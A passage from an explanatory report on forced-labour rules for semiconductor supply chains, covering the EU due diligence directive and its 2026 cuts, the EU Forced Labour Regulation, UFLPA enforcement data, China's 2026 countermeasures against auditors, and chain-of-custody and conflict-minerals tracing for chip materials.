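Compensation for victims is less certain. The 2024 version made a company liable throughout the EU if it intentionally or negligently failed to prevent or stop harm and thereby caused damage. The 2026 amendment deleted that rule and left liability to national law. If a court holds a company liable, the victim has a right to full compensation. Victims must have at least five years to sue, and courts can order the company to hand over relevant evidence.

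The amendment also removed a requirement that the directive's liability rules apply even where a foreign law would normally govern the claim. Under the EU's general rules, the law of the place where the damage occurred usually governs. A worker harmed at a Chinese smelter might have to base a claim against a Dutch company on Chinese law, unless the Netherlands chose to make its own rules mandatory.

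This loss may be smaller than it looks for chip companies, because the 2024 version already excluded damage caused only by a business partner. That would often include forced labour at a smelter several tiers away.

### What the EU cut in 2026, and why

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1760 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the version in force before the cuts, contains the older thresholds and duties. The European Parliament's *Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence*, a summary of the 2024 act, gives the original timetable.

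| | 2024 version | After the 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| EU companies | Over 1,000 employees and €450 million turnover | Over 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion turnover |
| Non-EU companies | Over €450 million turnover in the EU | Over €1.5 billion turnover in the EU |
| First search for risks | Map the company's own operations and those of its partners | Scope general areas from reasonably available information |
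| Last resort | Suspend the relationship; end it if the harm is severe and efforts fail | Suspend the relationship |
| Maximum fine | At least 5 per cent of worldwide turnover | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover |
| Civil liability | EU-wide rule | National law |
| Climate transition plan | Required | Not required |
| Start | In stages, July 2027 to July 2029 | July 2029 for all |

The European Union justifies the cuts on grounds of cost and competitiveness. In the recitals, it cites a report on European competitiveness that called the due diligence framework "a major source of regulatory burden". It argues that the largest companies have the most influence over their suppliers and the most money to spend on due diligence. It also says smaller companies needed relief because large customers were likely to pass their obligations down to them.

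Critics say the cuts reduce coverage and accountability. The 2024 version covered about 6,000 EU companies, according to Carey's *European Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive comes in to force*. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which tracks companies' human rights records, defends that version as a compromise reached after long negotiations. It says the common liability rule gave more weight to victims' right to a remedy and made the law clearer for businesses. The 2024 text also included protections for smaller suppliers, so the cuts were not the only way to protect them.

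The argument about size fits the semiconductor industry poorly. The duty still covers the largest European chip companies, but not Siltronic, which the 2024 thresholds would have included. Siltronic makes wafers, so it is closer to the source of the silicon than NXP or Infineon and better placed to identify the main risk in the chip itself. Large customers can still ask it for information, but only within the limits on such requests.

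By July 2031 the Commission must review the thresholds and consider in particular whether to return to 1,000 employees and €450 million, and whether to cover companies in high-risk sectors.

Some countries had their own laws before the directive. Germany's Supply Chain Due Diligence Act, in force since 2023, mainly covers a company's own operations and its direct suppliers. France's 2017 duty of vigilance law requires very large companies to publish and carry out a plan for preventing abuses, and allows victims to sue. The amended directive lets both countries narrow these laws to match it, and stops member states from setting stricter general duties on the core steps of due diligence.

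### How the Forced Labour Regulation works

The product ban has no size threshold. Jones Day's *EU Forced Labor Guidelines* (2026) notes that it applies to all products and to every company active in the EU, even those with no office there. It therefore covers both Siltronic and a ten-person firm that imports circuit boards. The ban also applies to exports from the EU. Covington's *European Commission Publishes Forced Labour Regulation Guidelines* (2026) confirms that it applies wherever in the supply chain the forced labour occurred.

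According to Slaughter and May's *European Commission publishes guidelines for the Forced Labour Regulation*, "product" includes extracted minerals as well as manufactured goods. Officials could therefore act against a shipment of quartz or silicon, a wafer, a packaged chip or a complete server.

National authorities investigate suspected forced labour in their own countries. The Commission investigates cases outside the EU, according to a briefing by the International Cocoa Initiative, a foundation that works on forced and child labour in cocoa farming. The Commission would therefore usually investigate cases involving the materials in a chip.

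Investigators choose cases by risk. According to Mondaq's *The EU Forced Labour Regulation*, they weigh the scale and severity of the suspected forced labour, the volume of products on sale, and the share of the final product that the suspect part makes up. A cheap capacitor made with forced labour would be a small share of an expensive server. Selling the server would still be illegal, but the Commission would probably investigate the capacitors first.

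In the preliminary phase of a case, the authority asks the company what it has done to identify and deal with the risk of forced labour, and the company has 30 working days to reply. If the authority still has a well-founded suspicion, it opens a formal investigation, which it should try to finish within nine months. The burden of proof is on the authority.

That burden is lighter when a company or a public authority refuses to provide information or provides misleading information, because investigators may then decide on the basis of other available facts. They can inspect a factory outside the EU only if the company agrees and its government does not object. In a Xinjiang case they would probably have to rely on trade records, published research and the testimony of people who have left the region. But a refusal to cooperate could itself count heavily against an importer.

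If the authority finds forced labour, it bans the product and orders the company to withdraw and dispose of unsold stock. The order does not cover products that have already reached their final users. A company that removes the forced labour from its supply chain can ask the authority to lift the ban from then on. Companies that disobey a decision face fines, which each member state sets.

### A tainted component

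If forced labour was used to make a replaceable part of a product, the regulation requires the company to dispose of only that part.

If the factory in Mexico shipped the 500 server boards from the earlier example to Rotterdam in 2028, customs officers would not stop them merely because a capacitor might contain foil from Xinjiang. If the Commission later proved forced labour and banned boards with those capacitors, the importer could replace the capacitors and sell the boards. That might not be worth the work, since a board can hold hundreds of them.

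Silicon cannot be removed from a finished chip, so if the forced labour occurred at the smelter, the replaceable part would presumably be the whole chip. The importer could save the board by fitting a different chip, but a specialised processor may have no substitute that works in the same socket.

If a product is of strategic or critical importance to the EU, the authority can order the company to withhold it for a set period, rather than dispose of it, while the company eliminates the forced labour. Scarce chips are an obvious candidate, but it will be unclear how readily the Commission would use this exception until it decides its first cases.

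### What the 2026 guidelines add

The Commission published non-binding guidelines on the EU Forced Labour Regulation on 26 June 2026. They cover the investigative process, penalties and due diligence, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Guidelines on the EU Forced Labour Regulation* (2026).

Electronics companies have more to gain from a planned database of forced-labour risks by region and product, which was due by 14 June 2026. Van Bael & Bellis' *European Commission publishes Forced Labour Single Portal and guidelines* (2026) reported in July that the Commission had opened its online portal without the database or the channel for reporting suspicious products. At that point, a capacitor buyer could not look up whether the EU considered aluminium foil from a particular region high-risk.

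A database entry would show a company where to look and make it harder for the company to claim later that it had no reason to look. The entry would not prove anything about a particular capacitor.

### Proof by documents and proof by process

The US ban relies on documents about particular goods, while the CSDDD relies on evidence of how the company looked for harm and what it did next. The Forced Labour Regulation draws on both kinds of evidence.

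| | US Xinjiang ban | CSDDD | EU Forced Labour Regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of the decision | Goods in a shipment | The company's conduct | A product |
| Who must prove the case | Importer, once the presumption applies | Regulator, using records the company must keep | Commission or national authority |
| Most useful evidence | Records that trace the goods to their raw materials | Risk assessments, contracts and a record of action | Evidence of due diligence at first, then evidence about the product |
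| If the process was good but forced labour remains | Goods stay out | Company may have complied in full | Ban still applies |

According to the CSDDD's recitals, a company that does everything the directive requires but still misses an abuse would not be penalised. By contrast, Sidley's *EU Forced Labor Regulation Moves Toward Implementation* describes the Forced Labour Regulation as strict liability, meaning that a breach does not depend on fault. The ban is meant to keep goods made with forced labour off the market, and an importer's diligence does not change how the goods were made.

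The regulation creates no new due diligence duty, but a company that can show in the preliminary phase that it found and removed the risk may avoid a formal investigation. If it has never examined its supply chain, it will have little to tell the Commission in 30 working days. Jones Day asks whether the guidelines therefore make due diligence mandatory in practice.

Requiring documents can exclude a clean product because one supplier has lost its records, while even a good process can let a tainted product through. Requiring a good process is much more practical for a supply chain as long as a chip's, because the company can concentrate on a few high-risk points, but the buyer of any single chip learns little about where its silicon came from.

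The CSDDD and the Forced Labour Regulation can conflict over the same purchase. If a chip company discovers forced labour at a supplier and agrees a credible plan to end it within a year, the CSDDD allows the company to keep buying from that supplier during the year without a fine. But the Forced Labour Regulation bans the company from selling in the EU anything made with those supplies.

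## How have the bans been applied to electronics, and what have they changed?

US customs officers have stopped nearly $4 billion of goods under the UFLPA since June 2022. About four-fifths of that value falls under a tariff heading that covers mostly solar cells and panels. It is unclear whether officers have ever stopped a shipment of bare chips. Importers have moved away from Xinjiang, at least for goods they sell in the United States, but there is very little evidence of how this has affected workers there.

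### Why the published totals disagree

Customs publishes its UFLPA figures on an online dashboard, and lawyers and journalists take totals from it for different periods. Troutman Pepper Locke's *High-Voltage Enforcement* (2026) gives a total of $3.81 billion for more than 18,000 shipments between June 2022 and early 2026. McAllister and colleagues give $295 million because they count only from October 2024, the start of the US government's 2025 fiscal year, to April 2026.

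Groom (2026), reporting for Reuters, found that the value of stopped shipments fell from $1.78 billion in 2024 to $187.7 million in 2025. The value fell so much because Customs had turned to cheaper goods.

Comparing numbers of shipments is riskier. According to CBP's *Revamped Forced Labor Website and 2026 Update* (2026), Customs began counting each import transaction separately in January 2026. One shipment under the old method may therefore now count as several. By August 2025 Customs had denied entry to just over 10,000 shipments worth nearly $900 million, according to Thompson Hine's *UFLPA Annual Strategy Update* (2025). A year later, Troutman Pepper Locke's *DHS Adds 43 Companies to UFLPA Entity List in Largest-Ever Single Expansion* (2026) put the total at more than 24,300 shipments worth nearly $1 billion. The number of shipments more than doubled while their value rose by only about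 a tenth, so most of the increase in shipments probably comes from the new method.

The table below separates the two methods. The 2023 figures are from Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Forced Labor Enforcement Efforts Increasing* (2023) and *CBP Updates Forced Labor Enforcement Statistics*. The values for calendar years 2024 and 2025 are from Groom, the fiscal 2025 figures are from Troutman Pepper Locke, and the last row is from McAllister and colleagues.

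| Period | Shipments stopped | Value | Outcome when published | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 to May 2023 | 4,269 | – | 38% released, 16% denied, 46% pending | Old |
| October to December 2023 | 1,146 | $483 million | 20% released, 17% denied, 62% pending | Old |
| Calendar 2024 | – | $1.78 billion | – | – |
| Fiscal 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025) | About 7,325 | – | About 6.5% released | Old |
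| Calendar 2025 | – | $187.7 million | – | – |
| October 2024 to April 2026 | 17,651 | $295 million | 62% denied | New |

The value of goods stopped by Customs began to fall before the change of president. It was $171 million in October 2023 and $31.7 million in October 2024, according to NOTUS's *The Government Quietly Changed How It’s Enacting a Forced Labor Import Ban* (2025). By February 2025 the monthly figure had fallen to $9.2 million, and car and aircraft parts were replacing solar panels as the main target. One person familiar with enforcement suggested that solar companies had become better at complying. John Foote, a trade lawyer, told NOTUS that these companies had "definitely" not stopped sending the kinds of products that used to worry Customs, and thought officials had moved their limited resources elsewhere.

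Accounts differ on what happened the following summer. CSIS found that Customs stopped only 14 shipments in July 2025, but *Solar imports caught in Trump crackdown on Chinese forced labor* (Colman, 2025) described a sharp rise in electronics detentions since June. The July figure may have been incomplete when CSIS used it.

The release rates also differ widely because they measure different things. Importers have obtained the release of about 79 per cent, by value, of the goods stopped under the main solar heading since 2022, but Customs released about 6.5 per cent of all shipments it stopped in fiscal 2025. The first figure mostly reflects large solar consignments from the early years. In the second, a box of car parts counts as much as a shipload of solar panels.

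Neither figure shows what persuaded Customs. Congress required the agency to report every exception it grants and why, but most importers instead try to show that the act does not apply to their goods. NOTUS reports that Customs does not have to tell Congress about releases on that ground, and the dashboard does not separate them from exceptions.

### Solar panels, other electronics and bare chips

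The dashboard's "electronics" category covers chapter 85 of the US tariff and part of chapter 84, so it includes phones and computers as well as solar panels. In March 2023 it accounted for half of all stopped shipments and nearly 90 per cent of their value. Customs officials said most were solar products, according to International Trade Today's *Solar Dominates Shipments Stopped Under UFLPA, Though Excluded at Much Lower Rate* (2023). Two years later, a source told NOTUS that the electronics category was "pretty much only solar."

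The 2026 dashboard breaks the data down by four-digit tariff heading, which makes this easier to check. Groom found that heading 8541 accounted for $3.26 billion of the $3.94 billion stopped since 2022, or 82 per cent. Most of the stopped solar goods came from Malaysia, Vietnam and Thailand.

Heading 8541, officially called "semiconductor devices", includes diodes and transistors, but processors, memories and other integrated circuits have their own heading, 8542, as the tariff codes in GEODIS's *US Trade Representative Announces New Section 301 Tariff Action* show. The figures for heading 8541 therefore don't show that Customs has stopped billions of dollars' worth of chips.

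Groom gives no figure for heading 8542, and there is no well-documented case of Customs detaining bare chips under the act. The figure for 8542 can be at most about $680 million since 2022, because that is the total for everything outside heading 8541, including all the clothing, flooring, car parts and finished electronics.

Solar goods may still dominate the recent electronics figures. McAllister and colleagues attribute $180 million of their $295 million total to electronics, but do not list solar separately. In January 2026 Customs stopped 23 shipments from Ethiopia under heading 8541, worth over $16 million, up from four, worth about $1.7 million, the month before. PV Tech's *VSUN solar modules detained under UFLPA* (2026) links the increase to solar cells from a factory in Ethiopia.

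Officers have good reason to stop finished products more often than chips. They choose targets largely by material and supplier, and most chip-grade polysilicon comes from outside China. A finished server contains many other materials and components, any of which could be linked to Xinjiang. Many chips also reach the United States already soldered to a board, so if Customs stopped a server because of the silicon in its processor, the dashboard would record the shipment as a computer.

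### From Hoshine to Hunan Aihua

The US first acted against a major silicon supplier before the UFLPA, when Customs issued a withhold release order against Hoshine Silicon Industry and its subsidiaries on 24 June 2021. Hoshine smelts quartz into metallurgical-grade silicon, the material most likely to link a chip to Xinjiang. The order also covers goods that other companies make from Hoshine's silicon, so in principle it extends to wafers and chips. However, Fortune's *US blocks solar panel materials from China over labor abuses* (2021) shows that the government's main concern was solar power. The UFLPA dashboard excludes detentions under withhold release orders, so it would not show what Customs stopped during the order's first year.

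In June 2022 the task force put Hoshine on the first UFLPA Entity List, along with three companies that make polysilicon in Xinjiang: Daqo, East Hope and GCL. They sell mostly to the solar industry, so a chip importer would need to worry about them mainly if its wafers were made from Chinese polysilicon.

The bans affected chips more directly from June 2023, when the task force listed the printer maker Ninestar and eight subsidiaries. Two of these, Geehy Semiconductor and Zhuhai Apex Microelectronics, design chips. Customs therefore presumes that a bare chip from either company was made with forced labour, even if its silicon comes from Germany, because the accusation against Ninestar concerns the transfer of workers to its factories.

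The UFLPA Entity List reached 144 entities in January 2025 and then did not grow for a year and a half. On 31 July 2026 the government announced 43 additions, the list's largest single expansion, which brought the total to 187. Many of the new companies operate outside Xinjiang, according to the Coalition to End Forced Labour in the Uyghur Region's *43 Companies Added to UFLPA Entity List* (2026). The total rose to 190 on 29 October with the addition of BGI Group, BGI Genomics and MGI Tech, which are known for gene sequencing.

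The October announcement focused on the companies' alleged role in surveillance (Newsroom America, *DHS Bars Three Chinese Genomics Companies from U.S. Market Over Forced Labor*, 2026). But the US government also accused them of buying materials from Xinjiang or helping Xinjiang's government to move workers, according to Tang's *US bans imports from 3 Chinese biotech companies over forced labor allegations* (2026). BGI Group denies using forced labour.

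Hunan Aihua, the capacitor maker added in July, matters more to the electronics industry than any of these. It supplies makers of consumer electronics, industrial equipment, cars and renewable energy systems, according to Freifeld. The aluminium listings include Aihua and Henan Guorong, another electronics company, and Alvarez & Marsal (2026) describe these listings as extending the act's coverage into electronic components.

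Aihua's listing is too recent for trade figures to show how many boards Customs has stopped because of it.

### How far trade has moved

CSIS cites two studies of imports. One, published by the research institute RAND in January 2025, examined US trade from the signing of the act in December 2021 to the first quarter of 2023. Direct imports from Xinjiang fell steeply, but imports from China of goods at risk of forced labour fell only slightly. Many US companies were still linked to Xinjiang firms through suppliers two, three or four tiers away.

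This comparison covers less than a year of enforcement, because the presumption took effect only in June 2022. It also cannot separate the act's effects from those of tariffs, the pandemic and other influences on trade with China. Direct imports did fall, but direct shipments are the easiest to give up. A smelter in Xinjiang can sell its aluminium to a foil maker in another province, and the foil will not count as an import from Xinjiang.

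Sheng Lu of the University of Delaware studied two years of trade in cotton clothing after the act took effect. US imports fell from both China and other manufacturing countries, while US exports of raw cotton to China, Vietnam and Bangladesh rose. These results fit better with factories replacing Xinjiang cotton in the clothes they make for American customers than with a general fall in demand for clothing, which would not explain the rise in cotton exports.

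The closest thing to a controlled comparison is the BBC's isotopic testing of tomato paste labelled as Italian and sold in the UK, the EU and the US. Some packages from the UK and the EU contained Chinese tomatoes, but none of those tested in the US did. A worldwide change in the tomato trade cannot explain this result, because the test compared markets with and without the import ban, though other differences between the markets might.

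Solar companies responded by separating their supply chains. Bernreuter Research found that the largest Chinese panel makers had set up production lines for the US market that use polysilicon from outside China, while their other lines could continue as before. Chinese exports of polysilicon to South-East Asia, the source of most US solar imports, grew by about 700 per cent from 2022 to 2023, according to PV Tech's *Detentions of forced labour-linked solar imports to US drop in June 2024*. Factories there also sell to other countries, so this does not prove that Xinjiang silicon reached the United States, but it does mean that a panel's country of manufacture is a poor guide to where its silicon came from.

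CSIS concludes that enforcement encouraged shifts in polysilicon production but did not have the same effect further up the supply chain, in smelting, where Xinjiang's share of Chinese output rose.

Electronics companies could do something similar with capacitors. A board factory in Mexico might use Japanese capacitors for customers in Texas and Aihua's for customers elsewhere. The boards sent to Texas would comply with the import ban, but Aihua's foil suppliers might lose few sales.

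Companies can also sell goods that Customs stops to buyers in other countries. In a 2023 survey by the accounting firm KPMG, 45 per cent of companies that had had a shipment stopped said they had re-exported it. When Customs detained panels from the solar brand VSUN in 2026, VSUN's parent company said it would try to prove its case and, if that failed, sell the panels outside the United States for less. It expected to lose between $18 million and $31 million.

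The KPMG survey suggests that companies pay attention to the law but do not check very far up their supply chains. Some 85 per cent were following news about the act and 69 per cent were checking their suppliers against the list, but 68 per cent looked only at first- or second-tier suppliers. These figures are self-reported.

Importers seem to react most strongly to a listing or a detention. In 2022, researchers linked a Chinese parts supplier to labour transfers and named a German carmaker among its customers. The carmaker reported itself to Customs only after the task force listed the supplier in December 2023, and was then able to hold the cars in port and replace the part. If electronics importers react the same way, the Aihua listing will change more purchasing decisions than reports about aluminium will.

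### Have conditions for workers changed?

The losses to Chinese companies can be large, but it is hard to trace their effect on workers. A study published by the Centre for Economic Policy Research in January 2024 examined earlier US sanctions on the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, a state-owned conglomerate that runs labour transfers and prisons. Shares in firms the conglomerate controls did 1.15 percentage points worse than those in a control group of unrelated companies, a loss of about $129 million. The Chinese state then partly offset the damage with cheaper credit, lower taxes and larger subsidies.

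No comparable study of the workers exists. Researchers cannot interview people in Xinjiang freely, and CSIS says there is "very little relevant data" on how the act has affected those in the labour programmes. The state appears to have carried out about three million labour transfers in 2023, considerably more than the year before, according to official reports. The programmes clearly survived the first years of the ban, but nobody knows how many transfers there would have been without it, so it may still have had an effect.

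CSIS sees some encouraging signs. A few companies in China have said they refuse to take transferred workers, and the authorities have released hundreds of thousands of people from detention and dismantled some checkpoints. CSIS thinks it reasonable to believe that economic pressure contributed, but it is impossible to say how much, because the act took effect alongside sanctions, diplomatic criticism and changes in Chinese policy. CSIS also mentions the risk that US pressure encouraged the Chinese government to expand the transfers. It advises extreme scepticism towards any definite claim that the act has helped, harmed or made no difference to Uyghurs.

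Supporters of the ban reply that only the Chinese government can end the forced labour it organises, and that no import law should be expected to end it within a few years. In the meantime, they see value in keeping American consumers from paying for it. By this narrower standard the tomato test is a success, even if nothing has changed on the farms. Uyghur groups abroad also support the ban, and argue that any continued purchasing from the region legitimises the system.

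### China's action against the auditors

Independent audits are not feasible in Xinjiang, so the US presumption of forced labour leaves an honest factory there with no credible way to prove that its workers are there by choice. In 2026 China also made it riskier to collect evidence in the rest of the country.

On 7 April China's State Council published two decrees. One of them, Decree 834, contains the first Chinese rule specifically on supply-chain investigations and audits, according to Faegre Drinker's *China Doubles Down on Anti-Foreign Sanctions Efforts to Protect Its Supply Chains*. The decree does not define an "investigation". In *China issues new supply chain security regulations*, White & Case expects officials to concentrate on activities they think undermine national interests, and not to forbid ordinary commercial due diligence. But a company that asks a capacitor maker where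 its foil comes from cannot be sure that officials will treat the question as ordinary due diligence.

Decree 835 lets officials put foreign organisations and individuals on a "Malicious Entity List" if they carry out or promote foreign measures that China considers unlawful. Penalties include asset freezes, visa bans and limits on trade and data access. Debevoise's *China’s New Blocking and Supply Chain Regulations* (2026) notes that "promote" could cover people who lobby for such measures.

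On 5 August, five days after the United States announced the Aihua listing, China used an older sanctions law to ban all organisations and individuals within its territory from dealing with six US organisations. The commerce ministry said they had assisted US sanctions over Xinjiang, according to Xinhua's *China announces countermeasures against six U.S. entities* (2026). They supply much of the evidence that companies and customs officials use:

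- Applied DNA Sciences and Stratum Reservoir test materials to find out where they came from.
- Altana Technologies maps supply chains from trade data.
- Verité researches labour conditions.
- The Responsible Business Alliance (RBA) runs a widely used audit programme for electronics factories.
- Human Rights in China is an advocacy group.

The order does not specify what any of them did. Morrison Foerster's *MOFCOM Places the Responsible Business Alliance on China’s Countermeasure List* (2026) reports a theory among Chinese commentators that RBA audits had made compliance with the US ban a condition of doing business by requiring suppliers to show they used no Xinjiang materials or labour. The firm saw no official link to the July listings. In October, however, the commerce ministry described its countermeasures as a response to the earlier US additions, in a statement quoted in Global Times'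 *China opposes US blacklisting of three Chinese firms* (2026).

The order will hinder some methods more than others. Steptoe's *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) points out that auditors need access to factories in China, while Altana can work from shipping records and customs data in other countries. China can restrict some of those sources too. Foreign users lost much of their access to Chinese ship-tracking data after 2021 and to parts of the company registries in 2023.

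The day after the order, a Chinese chamber of commerce told mineral companies to stop all audits, training, payments and data submissions connected with the Responsible Business Alliance (RBA) and its minerals programme, which certifies smelters. Existing certificates will therefore lapse as they come up for renewal. The *RBA Statement on China Ministry of Commerce Decision* (2026) said that the organisation was complying and that its work outside China was not affected.

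Losing these audits may hurt American importers less than European companies, because US Customs already gives general social audits little weight, while the EU's due diligence directive allows companies to rely on them more. A countermeasure aimed at the US ban could therefore damage compliance with EU law more than compliance with the ban itself.

Companies also have reason to keep quiet about why they leave a supplier. Steptoe warns that a customer that drops a Chinese factory for losing its RBA certificate could face legal trouble in China for applying foreign rules, and advises companies to base such decisions on neutral commercial grounds. CSIS reports that many Chinese listed companies have already stopped naming their customers and suppliers. Researchers will find it harder to establish whether future changes in purchasing are related to forced labour.

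### Wider bans and the 2026 tariffs

Supporters of the UFLPA say other countries should adopt similar laws, so that goods refused by the United States can be sold in fewer places. Canada and Mexico already ban imports made with forced labour, and the EU's ban applies from December 2027. CSIS wants these governments to presume forced labour in goods from Xinjiang, as the United States does. It also suggests that Customs should at least warn them when a rejected shipment is being redirected to them.

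The details of each law will determine how much diversion this prevents. Without a presumption like the American one, goods that Customs refused in Texas could still go on sale in Rotterdam. Even identical bans in every rich country would leave China's own market open, so suppliers would still have a reason to keep separate supply lines, although doing so would be less profitable because the clean line would have to serve more customers.

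The United States has begun using tariffs to press other governments to block imports made with forced labour. On 24 July 2026, Covington reports, it imposed tariffs on 60 economies that the US Trade Representative had found were failing to adopt or enforce bans on such imports. It acted under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows the government to retaliate against trade practices it considers unfair. It argued that foreign competitors' use of forced labour puts American workers and companies at a disadvantage.

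Covington says several more countries are moving to adopt or strengthen bans because of the investigations and pressure from Washington. Canada, which already had a ban, has introduced a bill to strengthen it.

A tariff of this kind penalises a country for its laws, so an exporter cannot avoid it by proving that its own goods were made without forced labour, even with perfect records back to the quartz mine. The tariff gives governments a strong reason to pass a ban but much less reason to spend money on enforcing it, unless the US government checks that they do. The United States' own ban, passed in 1930, had little effect for decades.

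## How can raw materials be traced into a chip?

A finished chip carries no mark of the quartz mine or smelter its silicon came from. To trace it, a company needs records from everyone who melted, purified or mixed the silicon, and those records help only if they kept the batches apart. Laboratory tests can cast doubt on a claim of origin, but no test published so far can show that a chip is free of Xinjiang silicon.

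### Why materials are harder to trace than parts

A capacitor stays intact from the factory to the circuit board, so a buyer can identify it years later from a code its maker printed on the part or its reel. Silicon is harder to trace because material from different sources can be mixed at several stages before it becomes a chip. A smelter may feed quartz from different pits into one furnace. A polysilicon plant can turn silicon from several smelters into a single stream of trichlorosilane. The wafer company then melts the polysilicon, sometimes with chunks from more than one delivery in the same crucible.

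Purification also removes the impurities that might have linked the silicon to a particular mine or furnace. Much of the silicon in a polysilicon plant leaves the reactor as a by-product, silicon tetrachloride, which the plant converts back into trichlorosilane and reuses. A plant that switched to a new smelter would therefore still have some of the old smelter's silicon in circulation for a while.

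The US International Trade Commission briefing *New U.S. Law May Impede Imports of Wide Range of Products* cites an industry group's warning that both companies and customs officials may struggle to establish the origin of raw materials that suppliers can mix together.

### Four chain-of-custody models

A chain-of-custody model is a set of rules on how companies must handle a material and what they may then claim about it. *Chain of custody*, the general standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), separates models that allow mixing from those that do not. ISEAL's *Chain of custody models and definitions* (2016), a guide for sustainability schemes, covers the same four main models but calls book and claim "certificate trading".

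| Model | What companies do with the material | What a buyer of "clean" silicon receives |
|---|---|---|
| Identity preserved | Keep material from one source separate throughout | Silicon from one known source |
| Segregated | Mix approved sources with each other, but never with anything else | Silicon from approved sources, without knowing which one |
| Mass balance | Mix approved and other material, but sell no more as approved than they bought as approved | Silicon that may contain material from any source in the mix |
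| Book and claim | Sell the certificate separately from the material | A certificate, with any silicon at all |

Mass balance can be strict or loose. ISEAL distinguishes versions that balance the accounts for a batch, a site or a group of sites. In the group version, which is the loosest, a company could buy approved silicon for one factory and make the claim on goods from another.

Book and claim suits electricity grids, where nobody can send one wind farm's power to one customer, according to the summary of ISO's *Chain of custody* standard for that model. In January 2026, ISO published a separate standard for mass balance, *Chain of custody* (2026). A draft summary describes mass balance as a way to attribute characteristics to products when physical separation is not feasible. Those characteristics can be social, so a company could in principle apply the method to labour conditions.

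### A hundred tonnes of silicon

Suppose a polysilicon plant buys 90 tonnes of smelted silicon from Norway and 10 tonnes from a company on the UFLPA Entity List. It processes all 100 tonnes together without waste. A wafer company then melts the polysilicon into ingots.

Under mass balance, the plant may sell 90 tonnes as clean, and its accounts would be accurate. But every tonne contains about 100 kilograms of the listed company's silicon, so the 90 tonnes sold as clean contain about 9 tonnes of it.

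| Model | Sold as clean | Listed company's silicon in it | Outside the US presumption? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segregated | 90 tonnes | None | Yes |
| Mass balance | 90 tonnes | About 9 tonnes | No |
| Book and claim | Certificates for 90 tonnes | Unknown | Nobody can tell |

Every chip made from the mixture would contain some of the listed company's silicon. A die one centimetre square, cut from a wafer of normal thickness, contains roughly 4 × 10²¹ silicon atoms. If a tenth of the atoms in the melt came from the listed company, the chance that a given die has none of them is 0.9 to the power of 4 × 10²¹, which is effectively zero. Further blending would lower the share in each chip but spread the company's silicon over more chips.

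The UFLPA has no minimum content threshold, as Alpert, Alsarraf and Katz (2022) advise importers, so the 10 tonnes taint all 100. In the summer of 2021 Customs suggested that its order against Hoshine, the silicon smelter, might not cover finished products with only a small percentage of Hoshine's material, but it withdrew the suggestion on 8 September, according to Mayer Brown's *US Customs Revises Guidance on De Minimis Content* (2021).

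A mass balance certificate could hurt an importer, because it is a sign to Customs that somebody in the supply chain may have mixed the material. The importer needs evidence of segregation, such as records of separate storage and production runs with dates that match the deliveries.

Mass balance is still useful because the plant did buy 90 tonnes from Norway, and if customers pay extra for clean silicon, it has a reason to buy more there. Mass balance might therefore help a company show, under the EU's due diligence directive, that it is changing how it buys, but it is no defence to a ban based on what the goods contain.

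### The conflict minerals rules

The longest-running effort to trace raw materials into electronics concerns tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold. Chips can contain all four. Foundries use tungsten and tantalum in the wiring on a die, and packaging companies use gold wire and tin solder. Armed groups in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) have made money from these minerals, for example by taxing miners for access to the mines.

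Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 tried to reduce that income through disclosure. Companies have filed annual reports since 2014 under rules from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator. GAO's *Conflict Minerals* (2024), the last in a series of reviews by Congress's audit office, describes the steps. A company first decides whether its products need any of the four minerals. If so, it makes a reasonable inquiry into whether they came from the DRC or an adjoining country. If it has reason to believe they did and were not scrap, it must investigate their source and chain of custody.

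Because the law bans nothing, a company can report that it does not know where its tantalum came from and go on selling the same product. An appeals court weakened the rule in 2014 by holding that the government could not force companies to declare that products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". In 2017 SEC staff said they would not recommend action against companies that left out the description of their due diligence. That relief still applied to the reports due on 1 June 2026, according to Skadden's *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1, 2026* (2026), although companies had to make a good-faith inquiry into the country of origin.

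The EU's Conflict Minerals Regulation, which took effect in January 2021, applies earlier in the supply chain. It requires importers of the ores and metals to meet OECD sourcing standards, and it covers conflict zones anywhere in the world. A company that imports only finished chips has no duties under it.

### Why auditors go to the smelter

A Congolese official told GAO that the DRC has between 4,000 and 5,000 mines for the four minerals. At the other end of the supply chain, a single electronics company may have about 1,000 suppliers. The minerals pass through a limited number of smelters and refiners in between, which GAO calls a "choke point", so an auditor can cover far more of the trade by visiting a smelter than a mine or a phone factory.

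The smelter is also the last place where origin is easy to check. Miners extract tin, tantalum and tungsten ore with some of the surrounding rock, which can help identify where the ore came from. In some schemes, workers bag and tag ore from approved mines, and the tag stays with the ore until export. After a smelter melts the ore, a buyer can't use the rock or the tag to trace the metal.

The best-known audit programme is the Responsible Minerals Assurance Process. Independent assessors examine a smelter's management and purchasing, and the programme lists the smelters that meet its standard. This applies the segregated model to a whole plant, so a smelter can melt material from different sources together as long as all of it is acceptable.

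The audit is only as reliable as the tags. In 2022 the campaign group Global Witness reported that the most widely used tagging scheme had let through minerals from unapproved mines, including some occupied by armed groups. A UN expert group found in December 2023 that due diligence had collapsed in one territory of North Kivu province. Gold is even harder to trace because it is valuable in small amounts and easy to melt and smuggle.

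Smelter audits would only partly work for silicon. For conflict minerals, the main abuse happens at or near the mine, and a smelter in another country can show auditors its records without revealing how it treats its own workers. With silicon from Xinjiang, the suspected forced labour is often at the smelter itself, where independent audits are not feasible. An audit programme could usefully approve silicon smelters elsewhere, but not in Xinjiang.

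### How an answer reaches a chip company

Companies pass information up the supply chain using a standard form, the Conflict Minerals Reporting Template. The Responsible Minerals Initiative, which also runs the audit programme, provides the template. GAO estimates that 95 per cent of companies that filed in 2023 surveyed their suppliers, and that 93 per cent of those used the template.

For the power-control chip designed in California, fabricated in Taiwan and packaged in Malaysia, the designer sends the form to its foundry and its packaging company. The packaging company sends it to its gold wire and solder suppliers, which name the smelters and refiners they buy from. The packaging company then combines their answers into one list and returns it to the designer. The designer merges this with the foundry's list and compares the result with the list of audited smelters. It can then press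 its suppliers to drop any smelter that has not passed an audit, use the results in its own SEC report and send a completed form to the server maker.

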